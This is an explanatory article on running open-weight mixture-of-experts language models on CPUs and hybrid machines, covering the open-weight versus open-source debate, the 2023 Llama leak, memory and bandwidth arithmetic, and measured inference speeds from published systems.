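# Open-weight mixture-of-experts models on ordinary processors and the spread of capable AI

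## Open weights, computer memory and the argument about spread

A large language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one through its developer's website or app, and the model stays on the developer's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, however, and run it on their own machine. Many of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts (MoE), in which layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Such a model needs a lot of memory to store but fairly little arithmetic to run, so a computer with plenty of memory and a modest processor may be enough. People disagree about who can now run capable AI without a data centre, how far the models they can run trail the best closed ones, and how much control over misuse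 a developer or government keeps after the model is released.

### What a downloaded model consists of

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Large recent models have hundreds of billions of them, and a few have more than a trillion. Finding good values is the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending without repeating it.

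A model processes and generates text as tokens, each often a word or part of one. To generate a token, a program passes the tokens so far through the model's layers, multiplying them by the parameters, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Engineers call this inference, as distinct from training. They also distinguish prompt processing, when the program processes many input tokens at a time, from generation, when it produces output tokens one at a time. The two put different loads on a computer.

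Downloading a model therefore means copying a very large file of numbers, along with some smaller files that describe the model's layout and vocabulary. A separate inference program has to load the numbers into memory and do the multiplication. Once the program and the files are on the machine, the model can run without an internet connection. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that the owner of a weight file can copy it, run it and keep it forever.

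A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several levels of access between closed and fully open. The first level is models that outsiders cannot use at all. The next three are models available only inside a single app, models that other programs can query through an interface (an API), and models that customers can adjust through that interface. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are more open, and releases that add the training data and code are more open still.

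### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to publish the parameters, the code for data preparation and training, and all the training data they can legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. The licence must also let people use, study, modify and share the system freely. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, met it, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, an early open-weight MoE model, did not.

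Some critics think even this is too lenient. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is the real source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold any of it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that requiring developers to release all their training data would shut open-source AI out of fields such as medicine, where sharing the data is illegal.

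This dispute matters less for the question of spread, because a person needs only the weights to run a model or to change its behaviour by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). The training code and data matter to someone who wants to find out how the model was made, and the Open Source Initiative points out that auditors without them cannot trace the source of a bias. A developer therefore gives up nearly as much control with an open-weight release as with an open-source one, while giving outsiders less to examine. Developers can keep a little control through licences. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and Meta put a commercial restriction into the Llama licence, as Sharma records. Such terms bind identifiable companies but do little to restrain an anonymous user who has a copy of the weights.

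### Processors, memory and what "running on CPUs" means

Two kinds of processor can do the multiplying. The central processor (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in every computer and has relatively few, flexible cores. A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply one operation to many numbers at once, which suits neural networks.

A computer's CPU and GPU normally have separate memory. The CPU uses system memory, the RAM listed in a computer's specification, and a workstation or server can hold hundreds of gigabytes of it or more. The GPU uses graphics memory, which sits next to it on the graphics card. Graphics memory is much faster, but consumer cards have a few tens of gigabytes at most, and their owners cannot add more. In a unified-memory machine, such as Apple's Mac Studio, the CPU and the graphics cores share one large pool.

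The first obstacle to running a downloaded model is its size. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 7 billion parameters fill 14 gigabytes and a trillion fill two terabytes. A program can leave part of the file on disk, but it then runs much more slowly, because disks are far slower than memory. The second obstacle is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its memory, because generating each token means reading every parameter that the token uses. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, while an MoE model uses only the few experts that the router picks, plus some shared parts. This makes it practical to keep an MoE model in system memory, which is large but slow.

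"Running on CPUs" loosely covers three arrangements. In CPU-only inference, the processor does all the computation and system memory holds the whole model. Hybrid inference adds a graphics card. The CPU handles the experts, which make up most of the file and stay in system memory, while the GPU handles the layers that every token passes through. On a unified-memory machine, the graphics cores may do most of the arithmetic, so the CPU label is hardly accurate, but enthusiasts group these machines with the others because they can also hold a large model without a data-centre accelerator. The distinction matters when comparing speeds, because a result from a machine with a good graphics card is of little use in predicting how fast a server without one will run.

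### How home use began

Running large models at home became popular after Meta's first Llama models leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered them under a non-commercial licence to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a file-sharing method with no central server to shut down. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the models came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and matched or beat much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, on benchmark tests. Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing with researchers. Meta also seems to have sent takedown requests. One user's copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline, but by then the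 torrents had spread widely.

Having the weights was still not much use on a laptop. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published a small program to change that. He wrote that *llama.cpp* (2023) ran on the CPU and that its goal was to run the model on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization, which stores each parameter in about four bits instead of sixteen. He had "hacked" it "in an evening", had tried only the smallest model, and did not know whether it worked correctly. It worked for the programmer Simon Willison, who reported a day later in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* (2023) that he had the 7-billion-parameter model running on his own laptop from a file of only 4 gigabytes. He had apparently hoped for years to run something of GPT-3's class on hardware he owned, and in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* he pictured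 thousands of hackers starting to do the same.

Gerganov and other contributors later added support for graphics processors and for splitting a model between graphics and system memory. Popular desktop tools such as Ollama and LM Studio came to rely on the program. In 2026, when Gerganov's team joined the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Willison credited the release with making local language models possible on consumer hardware. The models of 2023 were dense and, by present standards, small and weak. The models people now want to run at home are often at least ten times as large.

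The leak also set off the argument about control. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who went looking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried that each widely distributed model was another gamble, since nobody knew what it might be able to do. The newsletter item *Runaway LLaMA*, by contrast, acknowledged the risk of spam, scams and propaganda but judged that earlier open models had so far done much more good than harm. Bad actors would use the leaked file regardless of Meta's terms, which conscientious researchers respected. A Stanford team, for example, was holding back the weights of Alpaca, its own fine-tuned variant, while it talked to Meta.

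### The argument in four links

The worry that Clark voiced has since developed into an argument with four premises: developers publish the weights of capable models, affordable hardware can run them, these models trail closed ones by little, and the developer's controls do not carry over to downloaded copies. If all four are true, many people and groups can use nearly the best AI there is, and nobody is in a position to stop them. Each premise is a separate factual claim, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

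Release records contain most of what there is to know about publication. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. Sharma writes that independent measures place Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the wide spread of open-weight models inevitable. That seems too strong for models that do not yet exist, because companies decide whether to publish with each release and governments can influence that decision. The Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on the weight files of its own laboratories' most advanced models. No change of policy can recall the files already released, so if companies stopped publishing weights, the stock of downloadable models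 would stop improving but would not shrink.

Whether affordable hardware can run the models can be checked with arithmetic, speed tests and price lists. Two published judgements differ but are compatible, because one concerns small models and the other the largest. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* (August 2025) that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, develops such models and has an interest in the answer. The framework also concerns more demanding uses, since serving many customers or retraining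 a model takes far more resources than answering one person's questions slowly.

Benchmark-based estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly put open-weight models about three months to a year behind closed ones, depending on the skill tested and the method of comparison. These estimates can be combined with the hardware evidence only when both concern the same model in the same form. The open-weight model that trails the frontier by a few months may be too large for any machine a private person would buy, and the heavily compressed version that does fit may not be as good as the version that was tested.

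The last link concerns control, and the evidence for it comes from experiments on safeguards and records of actual use. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, close accounts, filter answers and send everyone a fix on the same day. Those measures depend on the company's servers, so they don't apply to copies that people download and run themselves. The refusals that a developer trains into the weights come with the download, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as much easier with open weights than with closed ones. This could change if, for instance, developers keep dangerous material out of the training data, which may leave less for an attacker to recover. Researchers have to test how well that works on models people care about.

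Even if all four links in the argument hold, they show only that more people have capable models. How much harm follows depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The law can regulate a publisher before release and a chip seller before delivery, but it can do little to control someone who already has the model file.

The question is a trade-off because the same loss of control is what attracts most users. A hospital can keep patient records in the building because no developer sees its queries, and a clinic with a poor connection can work offline. Researchers can examine a model's internals, which most closed services do not allow, and repeat each other's experiments. Speakers of minority languages can adapt a model that its developer never meant for them, and Tse and colleagues add that security teams can run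 one on their own systems instead of depending on a few providers. For reasons like these, *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, rejects a simple choice between open and closed, while *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that better tools against misuse would also protect the benefits by preventing a backlash. Independence from suppliers is perhaps the least secure of these benefits. In 2025 Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI, a system that used DeepSeek's model and Huawei's chips, but the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma observes that a country can keep the weights it has indefinitely but still needs a supplier for better ones.

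## Why a mixture-of-experts model can run on slow memory

The claim that affordable hardware can run large open-weight models depends mostly on how MoE models use memory. A computer has to store the whole model but reads only a small part of it for each token. The size of that part depends on the design of the layers. Two formulas give the memory a model needs and its maximum speed on a given machine.

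### One layer, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each token is represented as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer adjusts this vector in two stages. Attention draws in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token by itself. An MoE layer keeps the attention stage but replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts.

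DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example. Newer models have overtaken it, but the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all the dimensions. A token's vector has 7,168 numbers. Each MoE layer has 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The router is a small set of parameters, one vector per expert. The program multiplies the token's vector by each of these 256 vectors and converts every result into a score between 0 and 1. It keeps the 8 highest scores and skips the other 248 experts, so it never has to read their parameters for this token. It then divides the 8 scores by their sum, which turns them into weights that add up to one. If x is the vector that enters this stage, the output is

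y = x + FFN_shared(x) + Σ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(x)

The sum runs over the k chosen experts (8 here), FFNᵢ is the network of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight. The separate x term means that the experts only add a correction to x. The next layer has its own router and 256 experts, so a new set is chosen there. The first three of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers are dense, so one token passes through 58 × 8 = 464 of the model's 14,848 routed experts.

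Despite their name, the experts in a mixture-of-experts model do not seem to specialize by subject. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) recorded which experts their own model chose for different kinds of text. The proportions were nearly the same for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles, and differed slightly only for a synthetic set of mathematics problems. The choice of experts depended more on syntax. Indentation in program code, for instance, kept going to the same experts. Someone who only wants help with chemistry therefore can't expect to save memory by deleting the experts for other subjects. The program also can't determine in advance which experts the next token will need, because each router works on a vector that the previous layer has only just produced, so the whole model has to stay accessible.

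### From 2017 to DeepSeek-V3

The idea of a mixture of experts dates from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues showed in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) that it could work at a large scale inside a language model. They wanted a network with more parameters, and so more room for knowledge, without a matching rise in computation. In one experiment, a model with 4,096 experts, four of them active at a time, had 24 per cent lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than ordinary models that did the same amount of computation, about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters.

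Shazeer and colleagues also ran into a problem that every later design has had to deal with, which is that a router in training tends to settle on the same few experts. These experts then learn faster than the rest, so the router chooses them even more often. To counter this, they added a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training minimises. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simpler penalty, α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and α sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is lowest when tokens are spread evenly across the experts. They also sent each token to a single expert, although earlier researchers had believed that a router needs to compare at least two to learn. They trained models with up to a trillion parameters.

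In December 2023, Jiang and colleagues at the French company Mistral brought the design to people who download models with Mixtral, whose routers choose 2 of 8 experts per layer. Mixtral has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for one token. Its developers pointed out that the memory it needs depends on the total. Mixtral matched or beat Llama 2 70B, a dense model, on most benchmarks.

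DeepSeek went further with many more, smaller experts, a choice that *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes as common in recent MoE models. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion total parameters and 21 billion active ones, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and 37 billion. DeepSeek also changed its load balancing, because a strong penalty can make the model worse. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert has a small bias that is added to its score when the router chooses experts but does not affect its weight in the sum. After every training step, the developers lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced this method, reports that in one comparison the method cut a measure of imbalance from 0.937 to 0.027 with practically no change in perplexity. DeepSeek-V3 still has a very weak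 penalty as a backstop, although *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is commonly believed to have none.

Mixtral stores 3.6 parameters for each one it uses, and DeepSeek-V3 stores 18. Developers chose this design mainly to make training cheaper. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls the lower training cost the design's primary advantage and lists personal use as a further benefit. The ratio of stored to used parameters matters for personal use because of the way computers read memory.

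### Two limits

The memory requirement is simple:

memory needed = total parameters × bytes per parameter

The speed limit follows from what happens during generation. To produce one token, the program multiplies a vector by one matrix after another. It uses each active parameter for one multiplication and one addition and then has no use for it until the next token. A processor keeps some data on the chip itself, but far too little to hold gigabytes of parameters, so it has to fetch all the active ones from memory again for every token. Reading and arithmetic go on at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Engineers call a task memory-bound when reading is slower and compute-bound when arithmetic is. Generation for one user is usually memory-bound, and a token can't take less time than it takes to read the active parameters:

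highest speed = memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Suppose a model is stored in a common compressed format that uses 4.5 bits, or 0.5625 bytes, per parameter. Four of those bits hold the parameter, and the extra half bit is its share of a scaling factor used by a small block of parameters. A typical desktop computer has two memory channels. If each moves 8 bytes at a time, 5.6 billion times a second, the bandwidth is 89.6 gigabytes a second. A dense model with 32 billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes in this format, and the processor must read all of it for every token, so it can generate at most about 5 tokens a second. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 17 gigabytes but has only 3.3 billion active parameters. The processor reads less than 1.9 gigabytes per token, which raises the limit to about 48 tokens a second. The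 MoE model can therefore be almost ten times as fast on this machine, though the two models may not be equally good.

The same calculation works for a much larger model on a server. A server processor with twelve memory channels, each running at 4.8 billion transfers a second, can read about 461 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 377 gigabytes of memory at 4.5 bits per parameter, too much for an ordinary desktop but well within a server's capacity. The processor reads 20.8 gigabytes per token, which gives a ceiling of about 22 tokens a second. A dense model of the same size would have a ceiling of 1.2 tokens a second. Cloud services commonly aim for at least 20 tokens a second for each user, according to *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

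These figures are upper limits, and real programs fall well short of them. Wang and colleagues calculated from its published speed that KTransformers, a well-known hybrid inference program, was using only about half of its machine's nominal bandwidth.

### Where the active parameters are

Every token uses all of the attention parameters, because attention is not divided into experts. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The 14,848 routed experts contain 654 billion parameters, 97 per cent of the model. One token uses 464 of them, which contain 20.4 billion parameters, matching the figure Wang and colleagues give. The other 17 billion or so of the 37 billion active parameters are the same for every token and belong to attention, the shared experts, the three dense layers and a few smaller parts.

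Almost half of what the processor reads per token is thus a fixed block, which is only about 9 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter. This block fits on a consumer graphics card, and hybrid inference keeps it there. The server processor then reads 11.5 gigabytes per token instead of 20.8, and the maximum speed for its share of the work rises from 22 to about 40 tokens a second. The system as a whole can't reach the full gain because the graphics card needs time for its own share, and the two normally take turns within each layer.

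Developers train the router to balance the load across the routed experts, using them all about equally, so putting a small selection of them on the graphics card would cover only a small part of the work. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the shared experts on the graphics card and leaves the routed ones to the CPU.

### What the ceiling leaves out

The speed formula covers only generation. When processing a prompt, the program can send hundreds of tokens through a layer together and use each parameter many times per read. With a 512-token prompt on the server above, practically every expert gets some tokens, about 16 on average, so the processor has to read the whole model, which takes 0.8 seconds. The arithmetic takes longer. Each token needs two operations for each of 37 billion active parameters, or 74 billion operations, so the whole prompt needs 38 trillion.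 Chen and colleagues got at most 5.4 trillion operations a second out of a 36-core server processor with standard software. At that rate, the arithmetic would take about 7 seconds.

Prompt processing on a CPU is therefore compute-bound. Wang and colleagues report that expert work uses up the CPU's arithmetic capacity at roughly 512 tokens. The delay is hardly noticeable for short questions, but someone who pastes in a long report may wait minutes for the first word of the answer, even though the rest then appears at a comfortable speed. Better software can shorten the wait, and Chen and colleagues wrote routines for this purpose. Sparse activation doesn't help, because a long prompt uses every expert.

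Long texts also slow down generation. To avoid repeating work, the program stores some intermediate results for every token it has processed in a key-value cache, and attention uses all of them for each new token. The cache's size per token depends on how the model's attention works, not on whether the model uses experts. Zhao and colleagues report 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache, and 516 kilobytes for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. After 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up 7 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3 and 52 for Llama. Reading another 7 gigabytes per token would lower DeepSeek-V3's maximum speed on the example server from 22 to about 17 tokens a second. Without compression, its cache could easily be larger than its active parameters.

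In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) question whether speed follows active parameters in practice. They compared OLMoE, a small MoE model with 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion, with Llama-3.2-1B, a dense model that needs about as much data per token. OLMoE was 10 per cent slower on a laptop and 31 per cent slower on an 8-gigabyte circuit board made for robots and similar devices. They conclude that on hardware with limited bandwidth, running time follows total parameters.

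Their measurements support this for memory but hardly for speed. OLMoE's file is about five times the size of Llama's, so if speed followed total parameters, OLMoE would have run at about a fifth of Llama's speed on the board. It ran at more than two thirds of Llama's speed, and about 50% faster than Gemma-2-2B, a dense model whose file is less than half the size of OLMoE's. OLMoE also filled the board's memory, forcing the system to compress some of the data, which may partly explain why it was slower than Llama. The number of active parameters seems to be a fair guide to speed as long as the model fits comfortably in memory, though this test covered only one small mixture-of-experts model on two devices.

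### Why the advantage fades with many users

A company that serves many people at once can use each read of a model's parameters for several of them. With a dense model, the program reads a layer's parameters once and applies them to one token from each of, say, 32 users. This takes hardly longer than serving one user, so the total output grows almost 32-fold. With an MoE model, the 32 tokens go to different experts, and the processor has to read the parameters of all those experts.

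The number of experts involved is easy to estimate. Let each token choose k of E experts. If the routing is even, the chance that a token leaves out a particular expert is 1 − k/E. If tokens also choose independently, the chance that all B of them leave it out is (1 − k/E)^B. The share of experts that at least one token uses is therefore

share of experts touched = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B

If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, the formula gives the expected share of experts touched as 3 per cent for one token, 64 per cent for 32 tokens and 98 per cent for 128. *MoESD* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derived the same formula and found that it agreed well with the actual routing in two smaller models. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Qwen3, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, so 16 tokens touch about 82. The paper also measured how long the MoE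 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B took on a data-centre graphics processor, and found that the time rose with the number of experts touched.

Applying this formula to DeepSeek-V3's dimensions gives the ceilings for the example server. The figures below are based on the same 4.5 bits per parameter and 461 gigabytes a second, and exclude the cache and the arithmetic.

| Users at once | Share of routed experts touched | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
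|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 21 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 12% | 53 | 8.7 | 35 |
| 32 | 64% | 244 | 1.9 | 60 |
| 128 | 98% | 371 | 1.2 | 159 |

With four users, each gets less than half the speed of a single user. With 32, the server's total output is less than three times what it produces for one user, and each user waits half a second per token. A dense model with 37 billion parameters could in theory give each of the 32 users 22 tokens a second, as long as arithmetic did not become the bottleneck. At 128 users, the MoE model reads nearly as much per step as a dense model of its full size, so sparse activation saves almost no reading.

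In practice, the router's choices for consecutive tokens are correlated. In the middle layer that Jiang and colleagues examined, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert about a quarter of the time, twice as often as expected by chance. One person's text therefore uses somewhat fewer experts than the formula predicts. The reduction is smaller for a batch of tokens from different users, who are presumably writing about unrelated things.

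The same arithmetic makes speculative decoding, a popular way to speed up generation for a single user, less effective for mixture-of-experts models. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in one pass. For a dense model, the check requires reading about as much data as generating a single token. For DeepSeek-V3 on the example server, checking four tokens means reading 53 gigabytes instead of 21, so on average more than two and a half of them must be usable for any gain in speed. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found that counting bytes consistently overstates the time the extra experts add on graphics processors, by the widest margin in a model with small experts. It is unclear whether the same holds for CPUs, where reading is a heavier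 burden.

Other researchers change the routing itself. The method of Oncescu and colleagues keeps each token's most important experts and picks the rest from those already selected for other tokens in the batch. With 16 tokens per batch, it cut the time spent in MoE layers by 39 per cent for Qwen3-30B and 15 per cent for the larger Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *BASE* (2026) sets a fixed cap on the number of experts per batch and looks for the selection that changes the output least. Such methods could make a small shared server more pleasant to use, but they only reduce the problem, and users get slightly different answers from those the original model would give.

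Large services avoid this problem by serving far more users at once. Once every expert is in use, additional tokens need no additional reading, and the hardware can be kept fully busy with arithmetic. Oncescu and colleagues estimate that Qwen3 reaches this point at around 1,600 tokens at a time on a data-centre graphics processor. DeepSeek's technical report describes a service that spreads generation over at least 320 such processors, with one expert per layer on each, so that each processor has little to read. Chen and colleagues conclude that MoE models suit both huge cloud services and local machines handling one or a few requests at a time.

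A CPU can't serve many users at once as a cloud service does, because it can't do arithmetic fast enough. At the 5.4 trillion operations a second that Chen and colleagues measured with standard software, one processor running DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most about 73 tokens a second, shared among all users. Their own routines were up to about four times as fast as existing ones, which would raise the limit to around 300 tokens a second, still very little to divide among hundreds of customers. A server with slow memory can therefore work well for a person who wants a private copy of a large model, but a company that wants to sell access to the same model still needs graphics processors.

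## Speeds measured on processors and mixed machines

Engineers have measured how close real machines come to the speed limit set by their memory. Most published tests use DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1, which has the same size and layout but writes out its reasoning before it answers. Many machines are fast at prompt processing or generation but not both, and most slow down sharply when a second person uses them.

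### Servers without a graphics card

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, the engineer Matthew Carrigan posted a parts list for a home-built server with two AMD EPYC processors and 768 gigabytes of memory. He reported that it ran an 8-bit version of the model at 6 to 8 tokens a second without a graphics card.

By July, Intel's engineers had reached about twice that speed on a more powerful server. *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU*, a post on the website of LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, describes how they adapted that inference program, which usually runs on data-centre graphics processors, to use the matrix instructions in Intel's server chips. The server had two Xeon 6980P processors with 128 cores each and 1.5 terabytes of unusually fast memory. With one user and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it processed the prompt at about 540 tokens a second,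 started to answer after 1.9 seconds, and then generated 14.7 tokens a second. For this run, the engineers stored each parameter as an 8-bit integer. Generation slowed to 12.9 tokens a second with FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses, because these processors have no circuits for FP8 and the program has to convert every number first.

On the same server, llama.cpp took almost 25 seconds to start and generated 5.8 tokens a second. The engineers ran a separate copy on each of the two processors because a single copy ran more slowly across both than on one. Each llama.cpp answer therefore used only half the machine, which makes the comparison slightly unfair.

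The engineers also ran a dense model with 70 billion parameters on this server at the same precision. It generated 13.1 tokens a second, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-R1, which has almost ten times as many parameters. If speed were inversely proportional to total parameters, DeepSeek-R1 would have generated fewer than 1.5 tokens a second. Active parameters are clearly the better guide, but relying on them overestimates DeepSeek-R1's speed. It uses 37 billion parameters per token, so it should have been 1.9 times as fast as the dense model, but it was only 1.1 times as fast.

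Reading the experts can't account for the missing time. According to LMSYS, the new expert routines read memory at 1.45 terabytes a second, 85 per cent of the hardware's maximum. At that rate, reading the routed experts takes about 14 of the 68 milliseconds that each token needed. LMSYS also reports delays from Python overhead, which the engineers hoped to reduce for a gain of about 10 per cent, and from repeated reading of the key-value cache by different parts of the machine.

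### How KTransformers divides the work

Chen and colleagues designed KTransformers for a server with one graphics card. Copying the chosen experts to the card for every token would be far too slow. On their test machine, the connection to the card carried at most 32 gigabytes a second, while the two processors could together read 440 gigabytes a second from system memory. At 4.5 bits per parameter, one token of DeepSeek-V3 needs 11.5 gigabytes of routed experts. Copying them to the card would take 0.36 seconds, while the processors could read them in place in 0.026 seconds. KTransformers therefore leaves the experts in system memory and sends the processors the token's vector, which is only a few thousand numbers.

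In each layer, the graphics card computes attention and runs the router. A control thread on the CPU then queues the chosen experts for the CPU cores and starts the shared expert on the graphics card. Once both have finished, the program adds their results and moves to the next layer.

Earlier hybrid programs divided the work in much the same way but wasted a lot of time on coordination. Fiddler, a research system, sent the graphics card more than 7,000 commands per token, and issuing them took up 73 per cent of the card's running time. llama.cpp sent about 3,000 per token, which took up 21 per cent. KTransformers records the sequence of commands once and replays it for each token, which made generation up to 23 per cent faster.

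On servers with two processors, each processor has its own memory and reads the other's more slowly, at 125 gigabytes a second instead of 220 on this machine. Using both processors made Fiddler's expert layers only 16 per cent faster than using one. KTransformers splits every expert's matrices between the two processors, so that each stores and computes one half, which improved generation speed by up to 63 per cent. It also uses matrix instructions called AMX for long prompts, because they handle 16 rows of numbers at once. For a single token most of those rows would be empty, so KTransformers uses the older AVX-512 instructions during generation.

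Across three models and a range of prompt lengths, KTransformers processed prompts 4.6 to 19.7 times as fast as Fiddler and llama.cpp, and generated text 1.25 to 4.1 times as fast. The gain in generation was near the bottom of that range for the largest model, DeepSeek-V3. At 16 bits per parameter, it generated 4.7 tokens a second with the older approach and 5.9 with KTransformers.

Even then, the processors were idle for about a quarter of the time, waiting for the graphics card to finish attention. Chen and colleagues therefore added an option called expert deferral. The results of the experts with the highest router scores are used immediately, as usual, and the rest are added one layer later, so the processors can work on them while the graphics card computes the next layer's attention. Deferring three of DeepSeek-V3's eight experts raised generation speed by 33 per cent. With deferral,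 the user is no longer running exactly the model that DeepSeek released, but the loss in quality is small. In the 4-bit version, deferring six experts lowered the average score on LiveBench, a set of tests in mathematics, coding and other skills, by 0.5 per cent, while skipping the same six altogether lowered it by 13.3 per cent.

### A local server measured against cloud service

Wang and colleagues set out to match paid cloud service on a local machine. They list four ways local use falls short: users run a compressed or altered model, wait more than 30 seconds for a reply to a long prompt, get fewer than 20 tokens a second, and lose much of that speed when another request arrives. Their test machine had two EPYC 9355 processors, 1.15 terabytes of memory with a nominal bandwidth of 1,228 gigabytes a second, and two RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each.

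They ran DeepSeek-R1 in its original FP8 format to avoid altering the model. Other hybrid programs either compress FP8 models further or expand every number to 16 bits, which doubles the memory needed. Like Intel's version of SGLang, the new program keeps the 8-bit numbers in memory and expands them inside the processor just before use. It generated 21.5 tokens a second for one user with a short prompt and about 20 with 32,000 tokens of context. Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, Kimi-K2, ran at 22.4 tokens a second. On two broad tests of knowledge, Kimi-K2 and a newer version of DeepSeek-V3 scored within 1.2 percentage points of their developers' published results.

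The new system ran a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 at 28 tokens a second on this machine, compared with 22 for KTransformers and 14 for ik_llama.cpp, an offshoot of llama.cpp. With 128,000 tokens of context, the new system ran at 19 tokens a second and KTransformers at about 15.

For long prompts, Wang and colleagues copy the experts to the graphics card, which KTransformers avoids. Copying is worthwhile here because the card uses each expert for many tokens. The program copies the next experts while the card works on the current ones. One card processed up to 1,200 prompt tokens a second, enough to start answering a 32,000-token prompt within 30 seconds. Two cards reached 1,800 tokens a second and could handle a 45,000-token prompt in that time.

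This method takes at least 10 seconds per pass through the model, however short the prompt is, because the routed experts take up 654 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and a current connection to a graphics card carries about 64 gigabytes a second. The system therefore leaves prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens to the CPU. Wang and colleagues estimate that KTransformers would need around 100 seconds for a 32,000-token prompt. They extrapolated this from its developers' measurements on a different server, which stop at 8,000 tokens, so the size of the method's advantage over KTransformers is uncertain.

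The system only partly closes the fourth gap. When two people generate text at once, the processors compute one person's experts while a graphics card computes the other's attention. Total output rises by more than half, but each person gets 16.8 tokens a second, below the 20 that the project treats as the standard for cloud service. With six people, each gets fewer than 6 tokens a second. KTransformers slowed more when a second user was added, from 22.7 tokens a second for one user to 13.6 each for two. Reading a long prompt for one person while generating text for another works better, because each task can have its own graphics card.

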